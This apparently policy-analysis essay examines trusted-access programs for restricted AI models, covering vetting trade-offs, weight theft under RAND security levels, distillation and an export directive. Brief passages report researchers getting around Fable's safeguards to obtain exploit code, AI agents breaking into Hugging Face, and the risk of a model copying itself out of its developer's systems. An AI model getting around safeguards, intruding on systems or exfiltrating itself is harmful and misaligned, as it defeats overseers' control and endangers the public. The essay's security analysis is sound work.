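A verification requirement also inconveniences people who would never apply to a specialist program. Wybitul estimated the scale of this by searching the topics of a million Claude conversations for terms such as "virus", "immune" and "neuro", and found that 0.85% of conversations were on matching topics. The share about pathogens is probably lower because the search terms are so broad, although the data came only from free accounts and one paid plan. The share of users who have to verify might be higher than 0.85%, because a single restricted question would be enough to require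 it. Wybitul considers this burden acceptable, noting that one of Anthropic's earlier safeguards wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

### Honest applicants who fail

In the OpenAI user forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and then being told that the account was ineligible or the identity could not be verified. Anthropic's program had approved the same person instantly. People in another thread, *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, describe waiting weeks or months, and several of them had access before.

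In August 2026 OpenAI corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed the affected users' access to Daybreak Blue and apologized. It invited some of them to reapply but did not promise to restore their access. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a first-hand account by a user who lost access after more than a month in the program, then failed the new check.

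A forum attracts people with complaints, so these accounts can't show how often OpenAI rejects honest applicants. OpenAI may also have had good reasons for some of the decisions. But it confirms that applicants can't retry or appeal, and that its support staff can't override or explain a result, so it will have trouble discovering its mistakes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which seems a better policy, particularly for someone who only lacked a document.

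### An illustrative calculation

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access program and 10 of them are malicious. Also suppose vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

The company stops nine malicious applicants and admits one. It also rejects about 500 of the 9,990 honest applicants, or about 55 for each malicious person it stops. More generally, if M malicious and H honest people apply, and vetting stops a share s of the first group and wrongly rejects a share r of the second:

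honest applicants rejected per malicious applicant stopped = (r × H) ÷ (s × M)

The company can accept weaker evidence or demand stronger evidence. The table compares the original example with two other invented policies.

| Policy | Malicious stopped | Honest rejected | Malicious admitted | Honest people rejected | Honest rejected per malicious stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 3 | 100 | 14 |
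| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 | 500 | 55 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 0.1 | 2,000 | 202 |

As the policy becomes stricter, stopping each additional malicious applicant means rejecting more honest ones than the average in the last column. Moving from the lenient policy to the middle one stops two more malicious applicants and rejects 400 more honest ones, or 200 for each additional malicious applicant stopped. Moving from the middle policy to the strict one stops only 0.9 more on average and rejects about 1,500 more honest applicants, or roughly 1,700 for each.

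The number of honest people rejected for each malicious one stopped also depends heavily on how many malicious people apply. Under the middle policy, it would be between five and six if 100 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, and about 555 if only one were. Making the checks more visible might deter some attackers from applying, which would improve security but raise this ratio.

An appeal could admit many of the honest applicants who were wrongly rejected. Suppose reviewers reconsider everyone the middle policy rejected, and clear 80% of the honest applicants but also one of the nine malicious ones. The number of honest people rejected would fall from 500 to 100, while the number of malicious people admitted would rise from one to two. At £73 each, reviewing all 509 cases would cost about £37,000.

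This trade-off might be worthwhile in cybersecurity, where one more attacker would join many who already have capable tools, and 400 defenders could fix many flaws. It is much harder to accept for detailed help with a potential pandemic virus, because a single attack could be catastrophic. Companies should therefore set different thresholds for different subjects, and probably for different tasks within biology.

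Real programs provide only some of the numbers needed for this calculation. In 2024 the Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about 0.4% of the total. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. The low refusal rate doesn't prove that the program rarely makes mistakes. The program checks whether people fall into categories that the law excludes, and some who know they would fail presumably never apply. The program also can't count the approved people who have bad intentions but haven't acted on them.

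### Insiders, borrowed accounts and front organizations

The 18 Select Agent refusals show what a background check usually finds. Seven people were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one fell under a mental-health rule. The law also allows the government to exclude suspected terrorists, but none of the refusals was for that reason. A background check can't identify a trusted scientist who might do harm later but has done nothing wrong yet.

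The 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known possible case. Someone mailed anthrax spores to US news organizations and two senators, and five people died. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. He died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

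The FBI relied partly on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores in the letters had come from. The government stood by its conclusion, which also rested on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory. Some of his colleagues never accepted that conclusion.

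If the FBI was right, the attacker was a vaccine researcher with a respected employer and an obvious need for access, who could probably pass an AI company's checks today. If the FBI was wrong, the letters are weaker evidence about insiders, but the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 suggest that the problem remains. A colleague who notices something odd may be a better defense than any credential check, which is presumably why OpenAI's biology contract covers reporting misconduct. The contract also asks customers to divide the duties of people with special access so that no one person controls everything.

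Vetting doesn't stop an outsider who has an approved person's login details from using their account. Anthropic therefore requires organizations with Defense Access to replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, that tier will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. The higher tiers already require organizations to turn API keys off.

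These rules make theft harder, but they don't stop an approved user from passing answers to a friend. Anthropic limits deliberate sharing in its higher tiers by admitting only members of the team named in the application. If an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. DNA companies have a similar problem with resellers, because the company that makes a sequence may never learn who uses it. Carter and colleagues say current checks depend on resellers disclosing that they are buying for someone else.

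In a more elaborate deception, an attacker creates a front organization by inventing a company or imitating a real one. Acelas and colleagues gave ten AI setups a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs", with an address at pathosense.org. A real Belgian biotech company uses pathosense.com. All ten noticed most of the warning signs in the customer's profile, but eight accepted the false company, often because they had found accurate information about the real one. This was a single test, and the researchers didn't report how people would have done. Calling a number listed in an independent registry might have exposed this deception, but not a front company that had registered properly and waited a year.

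### Monitoring people after approval

No set of entry checks catches everyone, and OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its own checks to prevent all misuse. Monitoring gives the company another chance to catch it. Software can scan for dangerous requests and for sudden changes in how somebody uses the model, and a person then reviews the suspicious cases.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. In the middle example above, the company admitted 9,490 honest people and one malicious one. Suppose that each month its monitors flag 1% of honest users and have a 50% chance of flagging the malicious one. Reviewers would examine about 95 honest users a month. If the monthly chances were independent, the company would have a 98% chance of flagging the malicious user within six months. But a skilled virologist might need only one answer and could get it long before then.

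The FBI continuously monitors more than 10,000 people approved under the Select Agent Program and receives an automatic notice if one is arrested, according to its *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The program also inspects laboratories, sometimes without warning, and carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Sharing information would help both the government and AI companies spot an insider threat, because the companies see a scientist's questions but not the laboratory or an arrest record, while the government sees the reverse. But it would also give the government a detailed picture of what scientists are thinking about.

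Monitoring conflicts with confidential research even when no government is involved. A drug company may not want outsiders to see an unpublished compound, and a security firm may have promised its client not to disclose an unfixed flaw. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program stores requests and normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Most customers can't use the program through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock doesn't yet support these reviews. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic acknowledges that customers gave it feedback about data retention.

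Anthropic exempts some organizations from data storage, which solves their confidentiality problem but leaves Anthropic with fewer records if one of their employees turns out to be dishonest. These organizations would need strong internal supervision. Wybitul suggests using Clio, a system for studying how people use a model while protecting their privacy. Clio could reveal broad patterns of misuse, but a summary of many users' activity is less helpful for catching one person.

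The secure research environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data offer a partial alternative. Staff check results before releasing them, and the authors suggest also checking for dangerous sequences or laboratory instructions. A company could let a laboratory work privately with a model inside such an environment and inspect only what came out. This would work fairly well for a protein design or a large dataset, but less well for a short piece of advice, which a researcher could read on the screen and remember.

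### Companies, governments or professional bodies

AI companies now do most of the vetting for their own programs. They can decide quickly, observe how people use the model and cut off access within minutes. However, wanting paying customers could make them too lenient, and fear of being blamed for an attack could make them too strict. A person they reject may have nobody else to ask. Companies also repeat each other's checks, as they did for the researcher whom Anthropic approved and OpenAI rejected.

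Governments can find out far more about an applicant. For the Select Agent Program, the FBI compares fingerprints with criminal, immigration and military databases, and searches classified files and some mental-health records. A private company can't run these checks. But the government applies fixed legal rules that don't always match the danger. For example, someone who has used marijuana in the past year can lose access to pathogens even in a state where the drug is legal. Since the program began in 2003, it has recorded no illnesses among the general public from work in its laboratories. This good safety record is partly due to inspections and biosafety rules as well as vetting, and deliberate attacks by scientists are rare in any case.

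Professional bodies and research institutions are better at judging whether someone is competent and needs a model for their work. Anthropic already accepts certificates from organizations such as CREST, which accredits security testers, and a university's biosafety officer can confirm that a virology project exists. But these organizations can't search criminal records, and an institution may be reluctant to report a prominent researcher.

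Carter and colleagues suggest an approval that scientists could use with different suppliers. It could be based on existing institutional or government checks, or issued by a new certifying body. A pilot from the DNA screening project SecureDNA already links a biosafety officer's approval to the screening of orders. If AI companies accepted a similar credential, a vaccine researcher could prove her need once instead of several times. But a mistaken approval or a stolen credential would then work at every participating company, so each company would need to learn quickly when the issuer withdrew it.

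*Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, which discusses the US government's DNA screening guidance, records suggestions that the government should pre-approve customers. Respondents complained that the greatest expense of screening was having experts review false alarms, and a shared list of approved customers might reduce that expense. But governments have mostly left these decisions to companies. As of July 2026, Acelas and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction that explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers, though the European Union was considering it. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues for a single US standard backed by audits and penalties.

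It would probably be most sensible to divide vetting among several organizations. An identity service could confirm who applicants are, and institutions or professional bodies could vouch for their work. Governments could search criminal and security records for the few people who want the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government for its highest tier may already allow this. The AI company would still monitor use, because only it sees the requests. An independent body could hear appeals and publish how many people each program rejects and how many of those decisions it overturns, much as the Select Agent Program does every year.

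## Theft and leakage of the restricted model

Vetting controls who is allowed to use a restricted model, but other people may still get access to it or copy it. They might steal the weights, obtain them from an approved user, get into the service that hosts the model, or train another model to imitate its answers. These losses vary greatly in the damage they do, and the developer can reverse only some of them.

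### What each kind of loss gives away

Theft of the weights is the worst case. In a report on protecting them, the research organization RAND (2024) pointed out that a thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers are arranged), which the weights might reveal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. As with an open-weight model, the thief can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy.

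If someone at an approved laboratory that holds the weights passes them on, the recipient gains just as much and the loss is just as permanent. The developer's security doesn't help, because the copy came from the laboratory's computers.

An outsider who gets into a hosted service gains less than one who steals the model itself. They can ask questions and keep the answers, but they can't retrain the model, and they lose access once the developer shuts them out. Cutting off access limits the damage from a hacker who needs the model's help for months, but it does little about someone who wanted one detailed answer about a virus and already has it.

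In distillation, an attacker trains a new model on the original's answers. The new model is usually weaker and covers only what those answers revealed, but the attacker controls it and it lacks the original's safeguards. The developer can cut off further answers but can't delete the new model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might try to steal a model's weights. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

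| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that require more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
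| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A storage network with no connection to the outside world |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer worried about a disgruntled employee copying its restricted model therefore needs at least SL3.

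The levels are expert judgments, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 protections would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a leading model are so large. Suppose they take up two terabytes, and each user receives answers at 200 bytes per second. A site that serves 500 people at once must send 100,000 bytes per second. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief who used the whole connection would need about 231 days to copy the weights. A site that serves 50,000 people at once needs a connection 100 times faster, so the same theft would take a little over two days.

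With these invented numbers, a restricted model with few users is much easier to protect in this way than a public one. But while some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, others thought they wouldn't work and would hinder legitimate use.

### How far developers have got

*Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that companies don't publicly state which of RAND's security levels they have reached. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though companies would probably scale this back. A company that lets researchers do this falls short of RAND's benchmark for security level 2 (SL2).

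SL5 is still years away. A nonprofit task force that includes engineers from leading AI companies wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

Much of the burden of SL5 would be slower and less convenient work. Under the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive weights in an "enclave" inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there. Only people who have passed the strictest vetting may enter without an escort, and no one may enter alone. Staff have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Some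 necessary chip features don't exist yet, and manufacturers need years to develop them.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. This is plausible, because a company whose weights were stolen would lose a commercial lead, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack using them.

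The draft standard is a poor fit for trusted access programs. Thiergart and colleagues designed the isolated network for developing, training and using models inside the company, but a vetted security team needs to connect from outside. RAND thought ordinary products and practices couldn't defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A program that serves its users over the internet therefore probably can't reach SL5 for now.

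For the most dangerous biological knowledge, a developer could have approved scientists travel to a secure site to use the model. A few dozen virologists might accept this, but thousands of companies defending their own networks could not work that way.

Theft by AI agents is also a concern, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the risk that a model could copy itself out of its developer's systems. Their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at this, but they expect most defenses against state attackers to help.

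### LLaMA and the trouble with approved copies

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers whose applications for access it approved. They could download the weights. By early March someone had put the weights online, where anybody could get them.

RAND cites this as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It says there was arguably a second case, involving a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

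Like a trusted access program, Meta's process checked who people were before giving them the model. But each approval put another complete copy outside Meta's control, and one careless or dishonest recipient could make all the other checks pointless. In a hosted program, the company can close the account of anyone it wrongly approves.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how quickly weights can spread, but it reveals little about how much harm they can do, because LLaMA was far weaker than today's models. More people would probably be willing to leak a modern unfiltered model or pay for a copy.

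### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune's article on the report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed where to find the model from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned from data that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training company.

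Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Those statements don't confirm every detail of Bloomberg's account.

The group used a hosted model, so Anthropic could revoke its access. Despite Fortune's headline, nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, and it reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. But it still had access when the story appeared, about two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic either hadn't noticed the intruders or hadn't managed to remove them.

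David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also believed that China must already have broken in, though that was a guess. His first point is hard to dispute. The people who can reach a restricted model may far outnumber the organizations a company approves, and they include contractors who never applied to the program.

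The incident also shows that storing the weights in fewer places doesn't by itself restrict access to the model. A developer might keep the weights in one well-guarded building, and unauthorized people could still use the model through a vendor's login system.

Anthropic stores 30 days of Mythos traffic, including requests made through other companies' platforms. These records could help it find intruders, but only if someone recognizes the intruders' requests as unusual.

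### Copying a model through its answers

Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using it on Claude without permission, allegedly by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it allegedly sought |
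|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, which spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

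Anthropic was accusing its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported its claims as allegations. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. Still, it described its evidence in some detail, including shared payment methods and technical records that it matched to particular researchers.

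The listed abilities are mostly general. Anthropic later claimed that another Chinese company, Zhipu, distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models, which is a more direct concern for restricted models.

Anthropic argues that companies have released such imitations without adequate safeguards. Training on a model's answers to ordinary questions does not copy its classifiers, so the imitator has to build its own safeguards. But it may take precautions, as Moonshot did when it removed material on cyberattacks from the later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

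Fable also reroutes suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so that the distiller copies a weaker model. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The methods restrict access to the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story. The estimate covers only distillation that Anthropic can detect, and distillers will probably adapt. A 90% cut in a campaign the size of MiniMax's would still leave 1.3 million exchanges.

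In biology, filtering a public model protects against distillation in a way that safeguards can't. A distiller can collect millions of the model's answers without learning much about dangerous viruses, because the model has little knowledge of them. If the public model has that knowledge, the developer depends on classifiers to keep it out of every answer.

An unfiltered restricted model does have the knowledge, but few people can query it. *Deep Ignorance* simulated an attack by training filtered models on 305 million tokens of research papers, and the models withstood it. This suggests that a distiller might need 305,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, about twice DeepSeek's alleged total. A vetted team of 75 people would have to collect more than 4,000 each, which monitors ought to notice. The real number could be much lower, because answers written for the purpose might teach a model more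 per token than research papers do, and a distiller could start from an open-weight model that already has some virology knowledge.

People can exploit trusted access programs to gain fraudulent access to a restricted model. Anthropic listed security research programs, educational accounts and startup accounts among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and said it had tightened the checks on them.

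### Whether a second version adds to the risk

Creating an unfiltered model adds to the risk of theft if the developer would otherwise have only a filtered one. The filtered model's weights don't contain the dangerous knowledge, apart from whatever the filter missed, so the unfiltered version gives thieves something new to steal.

But many developers rely on safeguards instead of filtering, so every data center that serves their models to the public holds the dangerous weights. If such a developer switched to a filtered public model and an unfiltered restricted one, the dangerous weights could be stored in far fewer places.

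Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, and the sites are independent. If n sites hold the dangerous weights, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 100 sites, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with about 0.5% for five sites. The second version lowers the risk of losing the dangerous knowledge by a factor of 19, although the developer now has two models to guard. The numbers are invented, but any small chance per site gives a similar ratio.

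Real sites are not independent. If they all run the same software, a thief who finds a flaw in it might be able to enter any of them. In the extreme case, where either every site is breached or none is, the chance of a theft is 0.1% whether the developer has five sites or 100.

Sites also differ in security. If neglect raised the chance of theft at one of the five to 5%, the total would rise from 0.5% to 5.4%. RAND likewise notes that less secure extra copies can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection. Backups, test machines and the cluster that trained the model all count as sites.

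Thieves may also try harder to get into a site that they know holds the unfiltered model. But the yearly chance of theft at each of the five sites would have to rise to about 2%, 20 times the original figure, before the overall risk matched that of 100 sites. The developer can also afford stronger protection at five sites than at 100. Having two versions therefore probably lowers the risk of theft compared with having one unfiltered model behind safeguards.

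The advantage depends on how hard it is to undo the filtering after a theft. The filtered model would still be at 100 sites, with the same 9.5% chance that somebody steals it and tries to train the missing knowledge back in. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their own filtered protein models in this way for less than $80 in computing. If it were equally easy with a large language model, storing the unfiltered version separately would achieve little.

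The developer also has to guard the text it filtered out, since a thief could use this already sorted collection to retrain the public model. Know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that someone can give away a training technique in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

### Theft under each design

The same calculation gives very different results depending on how the restricted model is built. The table keeps the 0.1% chance for each of the developer's own sites. It assumes that 100 sites serve the public and that any separate restricted model, or separately stored module, is kept at five other sites. The last row adds 50 outside laboratories, each with a 1% chance of theft or a leak.

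| Design | Sites with the dangerous knowledge | Chance of losing it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model only | 0 | About 0 |
| Filtered public model, unfiltered restricted model | 5 | 0.5% |
| One full model with two levels of safeguards | 100 | 9.5% |
| Full public model, plus a separately trained permissive model | 105 | 10.0% |
| Modules stored only at the restricted sites | 5 | 0.5% |
| Modules on every server but switched off for the public | 100 | 9.5% |
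| Unfiltered restricted model, with copies at 50 laboratories | 55 | About 40% |

A permissive model barely reduces the risk of theft, because every server running the public model already holds most of the dangerous ability. Stealing a separately trained version, such as one of OpenAI's cyber models, would mainly save the thief from having to remove the refusals. Token Inoculation also belongs with the 9.5% designs, since it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the public weights.

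In cybersecurity, this comes more from the nature of the subject than from a fault in the programs. Hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a developer couldn't confine much of the skill to five sites, and has to protect every site that has the model. Rivals' open-weight models have usually reached similar abilities within months, and if that continues, a theft would give attackers a temporary lead. In biology, a stolen method for making a virus more dangerous would stay useful for far longer.

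Modules can match the safety of two separate models, but only if the developer gives up some of the convenience of modules. A single copy of Roland and colleagues' model that serves everyone needs every module in its memory or close by. A thief who copies the whole server therefore also gets the modules that are switched off. To get the lower figure in the table, the developer has to send vetted users to separate machines and keep the restricted module off all the others.

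Modules are also easier to steal because they are small. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had 49.2 million weights, about 6% as many as the model itself. At the same proportion, a module for a two-terabyte model would be about 123 gigabytes. A thief could copy it over the slow connection described earlier in about two weeks, instead of the 231 days needed for the full model. If the developer had published the core for download, the thief would need nothing else. Adapters can be smaller still, and the secret key that El Feghali and colleagues propose for unlocking published weights might be small enough to email.

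### Hosting the model or handing over the weights

A developer could easily lose the benefit of having two versions by giving laboratories their own copies of the restricted model, as the laboratory row in the table shows. Fifty outside copies raise the risk from 0.5% to about 40%, well above the risk of serving one full model to everybody from 100 professionally run sites. The 1% figure for laboratories is a guess, but a university group can't be expected to match the security of a large AI company. Even if each laboratory were as secure as the developer's own sites, the total risk would be 5.4%, about 11 times the risk from hosting alone.

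Laboratories have good reasons to want their own copy of the model. They could keep unpublished compounds and patient records in-house, fine-tune the model freely, and continue working if the developer withdrew access or went out of business. Hosting by the developer takes away some of these benefits and exposes the model to stolen logins and distillation. The developer can respond to those threats by closing accounts and tightening its checks, but it can do nothing about a leaked copy. For an unfiltered model with knowledge of pandemic viruses, hosting seems clearly better.

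As a compromise, the developer might one day send the laboratory a sealed computer that decrypts the weights only inside its chips, so that staff could use the model without being able to copy it. This is a form of confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded as a promising next step for protecting weights.

Current chips aren't ready for this use. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to help isolate their memory, and that commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attacks. A laboratory with the machine on its own premises would have plenty of time to attempt one. Until the hardware improves, a developer that wants to protect both the weights and a laboratory's secrets would do better to keep the machine in its own building and limit how much of the laboratory's work its own employees can see.

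## Who gets access and who is left out

A company that hosts its restricted model can decide who uses it, but its government can overrule that decision. Trustworthy applicants may still fail vetting because of their country, employer, income or junior position.

### Employer, income and career stage

Companies built most of these programs for organizations. GPT-Rosalind, for example, is open only to institutions, according to OpenAI's *Request access* page, so a virologist who works alone or is between jobs can't get it.

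Cybersecurity programs are more open to individuals. Anthropic accepts applications from independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse), and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. But individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelancer who wants access for developing exploits would have to start or join a company.

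Users also have to pay for access. Anthropic doesn't offer the program on its free plan, and Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits before they can use a Mythos model. Suppose a volunteer has Mythos 5.2 read 50 million tokens of code and write 2 million tokens of analysis. At Anthropic's listed prices, the job costs $480, which is negligible for a bank but noticeable for a volunteer paying out of pocket.

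At universities, access also depends on seniority. Only principal investigators (the scientists who run laboratories) or their equivalents can apply for Anthropic's subsidized plans for scientists. They can then add other researchers in their labs, so a doctoral student can join only if her supervisor applies and adds her.

### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Kahn (2026), an editor at Fortune, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls on national security grounds. A US official confirmed that the department had sent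 the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection can suggest where customers are, but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order didn't cover. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners that still had the older Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it.

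The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

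Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the order cut people off from Fable over help they could get from other models. Anthropic was defending its own product, though it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

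Fable and Mythos share the same weights, which makes the government's concern easier to understand. Officials may not have wanted to wait to see whether someone would find a much broader jailbreak.

Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. Fortune (2026) noted that the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. For a few days, Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, even though it had more safeguards than the version these organizations could use.

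The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also interrupted ordinary programmers more often during harmless coding and debugging.

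Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. The company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It said this order lacked such a process. OpenAI was under pressure too. DW, a German broadcaster, reported a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

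Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking the nationality of 200 million users would cost almost $400 million at Wybitul's figure of just under $2 per identity check. A trusted access program already collects identity documents from many applicants, so it is much easier to exclude foreigners from a restricted model than from a public one.

Nationality is a poor measure of trustworthiness. A Nigerian immunologist at an American vaccine laboratory may have a respected employer, a supervisor and an approved project, yet she would fail a nationality test that an American with bad intentions would pass.

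### How far access to Mythos has widened

Anthropic also gave organizations outside the United States access to Mythos. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion of Project Glasswing included organizations in Canada, Britain, much of western Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. Ten days later, the export order reversed some of this expansion because it covered the newest model, Mythos 5.

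| Date in 2026 | Who could get the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations (Mythos Preview) |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 12 | Nobody (Mythos 5) |
| June 26 | About 100 US organizations |
| September 1 | Certain US organizations (Mythos 5.1) |
| October 6 | Organizations and individuals approved for security work |
| November | The same, plus approved life scientists (Mythos 5.2) |

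Lifting the export controls didn't immediately restore foreign partners' access. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organizations in September. According to the technology site tbreak, people in the United Arab Emirates could use Fable 5.1, but access to Mythos was narrower.

That month the European Commission confirmed that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 to test its abilities and defenses, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). The confirmation came three months after Anthropic launched the model. ENISA's access lets European officials judge the model, but it doesn't give European banks or hospitals a tool to find flaws in their own systems.

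The October program seems to have widened access most. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, so people abroad can apparently qualify if they live in a country it serves. But the US government helps review applications for the highest tier, so a foreign electricity company that wants to use that tier to test its grid needs US government cooperation.

American agencies have also had trouble getting and keeping access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, which helps protect US networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after Glasswing began, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence,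 had lost access to the newer model.

### Defenders outside the programs

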